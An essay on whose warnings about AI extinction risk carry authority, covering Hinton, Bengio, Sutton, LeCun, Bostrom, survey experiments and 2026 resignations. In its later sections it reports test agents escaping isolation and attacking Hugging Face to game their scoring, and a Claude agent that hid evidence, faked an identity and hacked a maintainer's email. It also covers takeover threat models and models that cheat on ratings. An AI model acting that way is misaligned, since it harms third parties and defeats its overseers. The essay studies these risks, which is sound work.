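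Richard Sutton became a more awkward dissenter in March 2025, when he and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning. Barto had signed the CAIS statement, but Sutton had said he could find no argument in the warning. The 2024 laureates were therefore split one to one over extinction risk, while the 2018 laureates had split two to one.

Sutton's dissent is very unlike LeCun's. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for AI to succeed them and not to resist it. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that no single authority speaks for humanity or can decide how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that a handover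 to digital intelligence, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. He said people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

The last step of Sutton's argument is close to instrumental convergence, and its conclusion, a permanent loss of human control, is an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Sutton expects this outcome but does not think it need be bad. Citing him alongside LeCun as a second eminent scientist offering reassurance therefore misreads him. His forecast is closer to Hinton's, and the two disagree about what is worth preserving, a question on which a prize for reinforcement learning gives Sutton no special authority. He does agree with LeCun that language models are a dead end, because he thinks they imitate people and have no goals of their own. He would rather build goal-seeking systems, the kind Bostrom wrote about.

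### Goldman's tests

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. He thought that a novice who cannot judge the technical claims could still look at five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives and how well they answer the other's, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of each expert's competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

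Goldman warned that a count of supporters can mislead. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the danger is real. Once one expert has warned of it, a second expert's warning changes the odds on *H* by the factor

P(second warns | *H*, first warned) / P(second warns | not *H*, first warned)

Suppose one expert warns of a danger and a second then does the same. If the second was 60 percent likely to warn of a real danger and 30 percent likely to warn of a false one, the second warning doubles the odds that the danger is real, and a listener who had put its probability at 10 percent should raise that to about 18 percent. If the second expert repeats whatever the first says, the listener should not change her estimate, and the same is true of a thousand followers repeating a guru. Signatures on the CAIS statement are stronger evidence than repetition but weaker than independent warnings, because some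 people were asked to sign in an email that led with famous names. The agreement of Hinton and Bengio is stronger evidence than those signatures, since Bengio had changed his forecast before he heard Hinton's lecture.

The table applies the five tests to Bostrom and Hinton.

| Goldman's test | Bostrom, a philosopher | Hinton, a laureate |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and replies | A whole book that tries to answer objections | A strong argument about machines that share what they learn, and short answers on the rest |
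| Agreement of others | Ord and Russell agreed, most AI researchers did not | Bengio and many signatories agree, LeCun, Ng and Sutton do not |
| Competence, as judged by peers | An Oxford post, no standing in machine learning | The highest prizes, for neural networks and not for forecasting |
| Interests | His institute needed the subject to matter | He gave up a post at Google, and gained fame |
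| Track record | Few forecasts that anyone can check | Right about neural networks, mixed on their effects |

Track records deserve the most attention because a novice can check them. In Goldman's example, someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse arrives on the day. Hinton's great success was persisting with neural networks for decades while most of his field thought them hopeless. In 2016 he also said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Deep learning did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still needed radiologists, and he later said he had spoken too broadly. He judged the technology better than he judged what society would do with it, and a forecast of extinction depends on both judgements.

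In early 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer questions like that within the year. Bostrom wrote in his book that Go programs, at their recent rate of progress, might beat the world champion in about a decade. Less than two years later, one beat Lee Sedol, among the best players in the world. Bostrom and LeCun underestimated how fast learning systems would improve, while Hinton expected them to replace radiologists too soon, and these errors in both directions lower everyone's authority on when AI will reach a given ability.

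*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* reaches a similar verdict on the laureates and LeCun. It credits them with being right when other AI researchers were wrong, but notes that they had fallen behind the people who build the largest models and that they, too, missed the acceleration of recent years. The essay would give their opinions more weight than most people's, but less than it would give physicists' opinions on the power of an atomic bomb, because physicists had a theory for calculating the answer. A forum comment in *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* argues more bluntly that technical researchers may not be good experts on this question even if they are the best available, because they work on local progress and do not forecast how progress across the field will affect the world.

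### Who is trespassing?

Another philosopher, Nathan Ballantyne, named the underlying worry in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). Trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgement in another, where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and then promoted large doses of vitamin C against disease. Trespassing is hard to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence and skills from several fields, because the trespasser knows part of the answer.

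Existential risk from AI is plainly a question that spans several fields. Estimating it means judging what networks will be able to do, whether training gives them goals, how companies and governments will behave under pressure, and how to assign a probability to something that has never happened. Hardly anyone can do this without what Ballantyne calls trespassing, which is judging questions outside one's expertise. Bostrom trespassed when he judged how AI systems would develop. Hinton trespasses when he predicts how states will use them, and LeCun did so when he compared the danger to an asteroid, since that comparison depends on how careful every future developer will be. Ballantyne recommends more modesty and more work across fields, and the literature contains a little such work. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist, wrote with Russell, and two philosophers commented on Bengio's first long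 argument.

The best case for the laureates' authority is that the argument about AI risk depends on facts about real systems. Chatbots aren't built like Bostrom's cartoon machine, which receives a one-sentence goal and carries it out literally. Developers train a network on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust it with examples and ratings of good behaviour, so the system is quite good at interpreting what people mean. Someone who has trained networks for forty years can see which old fears this weakens and which new ones it raises, such as a system that learns to get high ratings instead of doing what its raters want. Hinton's point that copies of a model can pool their learning also came from knowing the technology.

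Philosophers have a different advantage: they are practiced in reasoning without data, where mistakes are easy to make. Bostrom wrote his doctorate on one such mistake, which is to take comfort from the fact that humanity has never gone extinct. Any species that can look back on its history will find that it has survived, however dangerous its past. Hinton's 50 percent estimate was another mistake, because it depended on how he divided up the possibilities.

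Toby Ord and two colleagues, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, described a third mistake in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An expert who offers an argument that a disaster is extremely unlikely should allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

During the debate, according to von Wendt, Tegmark put the chance of an asteroid strike, LeCun's comparison for AI risk, at 1 in 100 million. If AI risk is that low when LeCun's reasoning is right, but there is a 1 percent chance that he is wrong and the risk in that case is 1 percent, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. That is ten thousand times the asteroid figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong. To keep the total near the asteroid figure, LeCun would have to be surer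 of his argument than he was about the table. These inputs are invented, and a critic could choose smaller ones. The calculation also doesn't support a risk estimate above 50 percent. But it is a powerful objection to the claim that the risk is negligible, and making it takes no knowledge of neural networks.

A machine learning researcher already knows much of what Hinton knows about the systems, so she has less reason to defer to him than a newspaper reader does. She usually lacks practice with the kind of arguments philosophers make. On these grounds, the field had more to learn from the philosophers than from the laureates, though it was generally more receptive to the laureates.

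### Experiments on messengers

A clean experiment on how people treat authority, rather than how they ought to, would show them the same text under different names, as a reader proposed to Gates. Nobody seems to have published one on extinction from AI.

In 2024 AI Impacts came fairly close to testing the laureates' authority with an informal poll of about 500 Americans. Each gave a probability that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and answered again. About 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged, for an average rise of 1.3 points across the real arguments. The argument from expert opinion did worst, probably because it gave the experts' figure of about 5 percent, while respondents had started with a median of 11 and a mean of 24. Many deferred to the experts and became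 less worried, which shows that an appeal to authority can backfire when the authorities are less worried than the audience. One reader suggested repeating the test with Hinton, Bengio and Musk by name, and LeCun as a contrast.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people supported beneficial uses of AI more after reading that scientists agree about them. Campaigners could not honestly claim a similar consensus about extinction risk because, as Hanania notes, researchers disagree about its size.

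*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* includes the only experiment of this kind on AI researchers that used random assignment. Severin Field gave each participant one of four readings: Russell's essay on alignment, an old warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as the control, a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that did not discuss existential risk. Participants rated nine statements from 1 to 5 before and after the reading, including one that catastrophic risks are overstated.

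Readers became very slightly more worried, but by too little to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing, and he was the most distinguished AI researcher of the writers, but the texts themselves also differed, so his name may have had nothing to do with it. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and their ratings of most statements spread over more than a point either side of the average, so only a large effect would have been visible. Field suggested that experts hold stable worldviews, with one camp seeing AI as a controllable tool, much as LeCun does, and the other as an agent that may escape control. The result is at least as compatible with a moderate effect that his sample was too small to find.

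The Harvard study, whose very worried audience appeared in the last comparison of surveys, tested a single messenger. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case in his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

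*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that increase looks larger only because people chose from ranges and the median answer moved up one range. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and 2 lowered them.

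Soares is neither a laureate nor a noted machine learning researcher, so a speaker didn't need prestige in the field to shift this audience. But its members had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half already thought the chance of catastrophe was about even or higher. Some may have agreed with Soares out of politeness. He also co-wrote the study. The study had no second speaker making the same case and no group that heard a different talk, so it can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, had the same problem when it surveyed people before and after they saw news articles and videos about AI, because each item had a different speaker and message.

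The question is therefore open for machine learning researchers, whose change of mind is in dispute, but it would not be hard to test. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 47 to 57 percent in the share of researchers who put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, an experiment would need about 400 people who saw a laureate's name and 400 who did not. ESPAI is easily large enough, and AI Impacts already gives different people different versions of its questions. It could show one group a one-sentence warning attributed to Hinton, another the same warning attributed to a philosopher, and a third the warning with no name.

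## 2024 to 2026: who speaks for AI risk now

Hinton and Bengio both gained standing after 2023, but not because they were proved right about extinction. In October 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, for work on neural networks that went back to the 1980s. Like the Turing Award, the prize has no bearing on his forecasts, but he used his speech at the Stockholm banquet to warn that nobody knows whether people can keep control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. Journalists now cite the Nobel to explain why readers should listen to him. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), for example, opens by claiming that few scientists have his authority to speak about AI.

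Bengio took on a more diplomatic role. After the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked him to chair the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts write with the backing of around 30 countries. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. As chair, Bengio has to report what other people think, and the first edition fairly presents opinions like LeCun's. It records that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

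Bengio has more freedom at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. In an open letter published by Transformer in October 2026, Bengio (2026) wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and that he had a plan to raise billions more. LawZero aims to build AI that is safe by design, and its main idea is a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. This is close to the "oracle" that Bostrom discussed in 2014 and doubted would be safe. Bengio has also moved his own research to the problem, which few of the researchers in earlier surveys did.

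### What became of the philosophers

The University of Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The institute blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Machine learning researchers had no part in the closure. The freeze began three years before Hinton and Bengio spoke out, and also before Bostrom's old racist email became public in January 2023, although the email probably did not help him.

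Bostrom left Oxford and has written mostly about other sides of the subject. *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for if AI solved their practical problems. In a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence, he compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everybody now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Suppose a person can expect to live 40 more years, or 1,400 if a superintelligence goes well and cures ageing. If building it kills everyone with probability *p*, she gains on average whenever

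1,400 × (1 − *p*) > 40

which holds for any *p* below about 97 percent. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would cost them everything and a delay would cost them very little.

Even on Bostrom's terms, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one percentage point or more. About 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year, so existing people would lose roughly that share of the possible gain by waiting. Bostrom, the philosopher who made the warning famous, favours moving quickly towards the technology and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He now accepts more risk than Bengio, a computer scientist who once played down the warning but wrote in his letter that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable".

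Other philosophers went to work for the companies. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, leads Anthropic's work on the character of its model Claude. Joe Carlsmith, whose talk had come last in Gates's reading test, joined Anthropic in late 2025. When he announced the move, he put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits. Iason Gabriel works on ethics at Google DeepMind. They mainly help decide how AI systems should behave, which brings less publicity than warning about AI risk.

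Hinton has doubts about some of this work. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with *The Guardian*, he was asked about Anthropic consulting philosophers on whether AI deserves moral concern. He said that anyone who starts talking about duties to these aliens will lose the audience, and that he would rather be selfish and choose humans. But he does not avoid philosophers in general. The speaker at his own public lecture series in 2025 was Owain Evans, who has a philosophy doctorate from MIT and worked at Bostrom's institute before he turned to experiments on language models.

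"Displacement" therefore fairly describes what happened to the philosophers on television and in the newspapers, but not what happened to their careers. The institute closed for separate reasons.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, though people later invented sweeteners that supply none. They expect training to produce equally unintended preferences, and a superintelligence to kill everyone while pursuing them. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one.

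Researchers who work on AI safety gave the book a mixed but serious reception. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, called its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. He disliked the last part, and the book did not persuade him that everyone would die, partly because it omitted counterarguments he thought crucial. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, praised Yudkowsky and Soares for their honesty but found their view too binary. He thinks AI will become more capable gradually, so developers can learn from smaller failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be no chance to recover from a superintelligence's first failure, and that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over.

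The philosopher William MacAskill, who had signed the CAIS statement, wrote one of the harsher reviews of the book. He found it disappointing and thought its comparison with evolution was weak. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had played down the risk of an AI takeover in 2015, recommended it as essential reading.

None of these four objected that the authors were outsiders. If researchers had ignored the argument in 2015 because of who made it, Yudkowsky should have had as much trouble ten years later, since he still had no degree and no standing in machine learning. Under the capability explanation, people like him would get a hearing once the systems improved. But Shlegeris and Barak already worked on AI safety, and the book's large sales show interest among the public, so this is weak evidence about the typical author at a machine learning conference.

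### Hugging Face and the employees' letter

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to the Czech site SMARTmania, the two groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them so they could game it.

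Etzioni and Barber's objection that AI systems lack the agency the warning requires still stood after ChatGPT. OpenAI's agents, however, had enough agency to organise a break-in that nobody had ordered. Their goal was only a good score on a test their makers had set, but Bostrom's argument never required an ambitious goal. The agents resembled his mathematical machine on a very small scale, since they broke into another company's systems to achieve a narrow goal.

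Later that month more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). According to the Greek news report *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (Insider.gr), they included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories wrote that society may need the option of buying time, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

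The day after the CAIS statement was published in 2023, about 63 of its signatories worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The 2026 statement had about 17 times as many company signatories, partly because of hiring, and its list also included employees of other companies, such as Meta. The content of the statements differed too. An employee who thinks extinction very unlikely but worries about hackers could support the 2026 statement's option to slow down. But that statement also raised the possibility of restraining the work signatories were paid to do, whereas the 2023 sentence made no demands on their employers.

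### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that those developing AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone by 2030. He said many executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but expressed the same fear to him in private. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the posts at length, including a more hopeful passage in which he calls the Hugging Face attack a warning shot that made an agreement between American companies more likely.

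Coxon gave up his equity because he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports him saying that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This answers the common suspicion that AI companies' warnings are advertising. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. His warning was about what the race would make companies do later.

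Colleagues quickly confirmed what Coxon had written about them. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods work, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the risk from present models was low, and that he feared a superintelligence created by AI systems improving themselves. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts from other current and former employees. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious and said he did not know what probability to give literal extinction.

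In 2023 Hinton thought people would believe him more readily once he left Google. Hubinger, Wang and Wolfe spoke while still employed, about seven weeks after senior people at their companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". By signing, their chief executives, or at least their chief scientists, had made it safer to speak. The CAIS statement was meant to start a similar chain of signatures, but here many of the people involved seem to have already known one another's opinions, and they changed how much of those opinions the public heard.

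On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Hubinger had given the number first, and Hinton, a Turing laureate, vouched for it afterwards. Infobae reports that Hinton also said it would be just as rash to put the risk at 1 percent.

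Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure had no basis in science. Hinton answered in the *Guardian* interview that he was not making a prediction. He said that if somebody told you a car had a 10 percent chance of overturning, you would not get in. This shows what he uses the number for, but it leaves Huang's objection standing, because engineers can count how often cars overturn and there is no such count for AI catastrophes.

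Bengio told the news agency AFP a week later that humanity was "losing control" of AI (BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026)). In his October letter, he quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who keep their heads down because they think the race will happen anyway. He asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. Others think worried employees should stay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, told the nonprofit Palisade Research that he would quit if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

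### Why people listened to Coxon

NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists several better-known people who had already left the same companies with similar complaints. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future systems, left in 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, who had worked on the same problem, said many people at OpenAI thought something dangerous might be three years away. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a letter saying the "world is in peril".

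Leike and Sharma had run safety teams, whereas hardly anyone had heard of Coxon. His announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed publicly that development should slow. If reputation had decided who got a hearing, Leike should have drawn more attention than Coxon. The attack on Hugging Face, the most obvious event between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, may help explain the difference. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* likewise describes Coxon as lighting a match to a growing pile of worrying developments.

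Coxon's and Sharma's cases are hard to compare directly. Coxon used plainer words, and plainly worded posts spread further. He had taken advice from friends in the AI safety community, and people at nonprofits that had warned of catastrophe for years quickly shared his posts. Some of those nonprofits share funders linked to effective altruism, which led AI enthusiasts to call the resignation part of a coordinated plot. Hubinger's reply also mattered, because he was publicly agreeing with a man who had just accused Hubinger's current employer of recklessness. At one point in the following days, Hubinger's post had more views than the post he was answering. The Hugging Face attack probably made people readier to believe such posts, but nobody can say how far they would have spread without the attack.

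Coxon, who was neither a philosopher nor a laureate, also became known as "a face of AI safety" almost overnight. His credibility came from having helped build the systems and having given up money to speak out. A supporter of the messenger explanation could plausibly say that the public respected him for those reasons. But that respect differs from a scientist's deference to a famous colleague, and it is easier to invoke after the fact to explain why any particular person was heard.

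### Why Christiano's forecast alarmed Hinton

In November Hinton hosted three evenings of lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano (AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026)). Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, but he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

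Wells (2026) opens *Driverless* with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would make the important decisions on Earth, as humans do now, and that an individual would have as little success trying to stop them as trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover need not mean extinction.

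Part of his case is about how fast AI is advancing. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI led to more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had seen. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. Machine learning research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it. If they succeed, the result could resemble the intelligence explosion in Bostrom's book.

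The rest of his case is about how training affects a system's motives. He thinks a model trained on ratings may cheat to get high ones, and that penalising the cheating sometimes produces a model that cheats more cleverly. Christiano compared the Hugging Face attack with an attempted takeover and found that it followed almost the same course. According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, it lacked an ambition to take over fully and a view of humans as obstacles.

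He had an example of an agent that treated a human as an obstacle. Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his account of an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence, created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent would have reasons to treat people this way whatever its final goal. One agent in one evaluation is a small piece of evidence, but until recently nobody could have offered an example like it.

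Hinton had already shortened his forecast. Infobae reports, in Spanish, that he told *Newsnight* in September he now expected smarter-than-human AI in "maybe 10 years, maybe less". *That's Terrifying* (2026), from the political site Freedom Bunker, quotes him on the last day of the lectures as saying he had been scaring people by telling them it might happen within 10 years, and that Christiano was now saying 18 months. "And that's terrifying," he said. He planned to tell European Union leaders so in Dublin that Friday. Freedom Bunker is not a careful source, but the remark fits Shivaune Field's report that Hinton told the lecture audience superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

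Hinton's summary was also a little stronger than the original. Christiano's "high risk" refers to three years, and he told his audience of a "material risk" over the next six to 18 months. Wells's subtitle, that AI "will probably kill most of us", goes further still. According to Freedom Bunker, Christiano did tell his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but the most likely cause of death need not be a probable one. If someone had a 25 percent chance of dying in an AI accident and a smaller chance of dying from each other cause, an AI accident would be their most likely cause of death, but they would still have a 75 percent chance of dying of something else.

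Hinton seems to have changed his forecast partly because he trusts Christiano, who has never won a Turing Award. Christiano has spent much longer than Hinton studying how training shapes what a system pursues. That experience gives a scientist a better reason to defer to him than a prize would, and Hinton appears to have deferred for that reason. But Hinton was also hearing Christiano's evidence, so this example, like the earlier ones, does not clearly separate the speaker's influence from the argument's.

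### What the insiders already knew

Several people who spoke out in 2026 had known the case for worrying about AI for years. Coxon read *Superintelligence* while at school in Oxford and later lived among the rationalists in London, according to Hindustan Times. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, before he joined Anthropic. He led a 2019 paper on how a trained system might pretend to share its makers' goals. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, wrote his doctorate on mathematical versions of instrumental convergence, but he argued in a 2024 essay that many arguments for extinction from AI are wrong.

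| Person | Known contact with the argument | Warning in 2026 | What had changed, by their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | Read Bostrom's book at school | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Faster progress than he expected, and no slowdown by governments |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Worked at Yudkowsky's institute | More than 10 percent within a decade | Self-improvement coming sooner than Anthropic had thought |
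| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | Safety research since at least 2016 | High risk of a takeover within three years | Faster progress, and agents that cheat and hack |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | Doctorate on why agents seek power | Many researchers think they may be building something lethal | No change given |

Christiano is the clearest case, because he had published numbers. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. In the lectures he put it at roughly a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The earlier figure did not have that condition, so the two are hard to compare. The change in his timeline is much easier to see, and on 10 September he was already speaking of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human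 extinction warning*).

Coxon worked on pretraining for three years even though a friend urged him to stop because it might endanger the world. Like Bengio in 2019, he had accepted much of the case for worrying but found a reason to carry on. He assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, and told Hindustan Times that those years felt like "the warm-up to actual crunchtime". Meanwhile, the models improved at mathematics, his own subject, faster than he expected.

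Bengio's letter adds a motive that he mentioned less in 2023, when he explained his delay chiefly by his belief that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He now writes that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He regrets not listening to colleagues who warned him much earlier, and he does not mention philosophers. If he is right about his motives, his forecasts may have been long partly because he did not want to worry. In that case, a better AI system would have both shortened his forecast and removed his excuse for not worrying.

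The improvement in AI and the attack on Hugging Face can explain why these people spoke in 2026 and not in 2020, but they explain less well why the people who spoke were worried in the first place. Turner resigned the month before the attack, and Carlsmith had published his double-digit estimate the year before. At least some of them went into AI because of the older arguments, so the companies hired people whom Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already persuaded, or at least taught what to fear. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found the people for its 12 published interviews through personal contacts, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. The interviewees included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former doctoral student in philosophy who left OpenAI in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, who wrote a 2018 paper on AI safety with Christiano and Amodei and now puts the chance of extinction at about half.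 These are the people inside AI companies who were most likely to speak, and they had started out much closer to the philosophers than the average author in the ESPAI survey.
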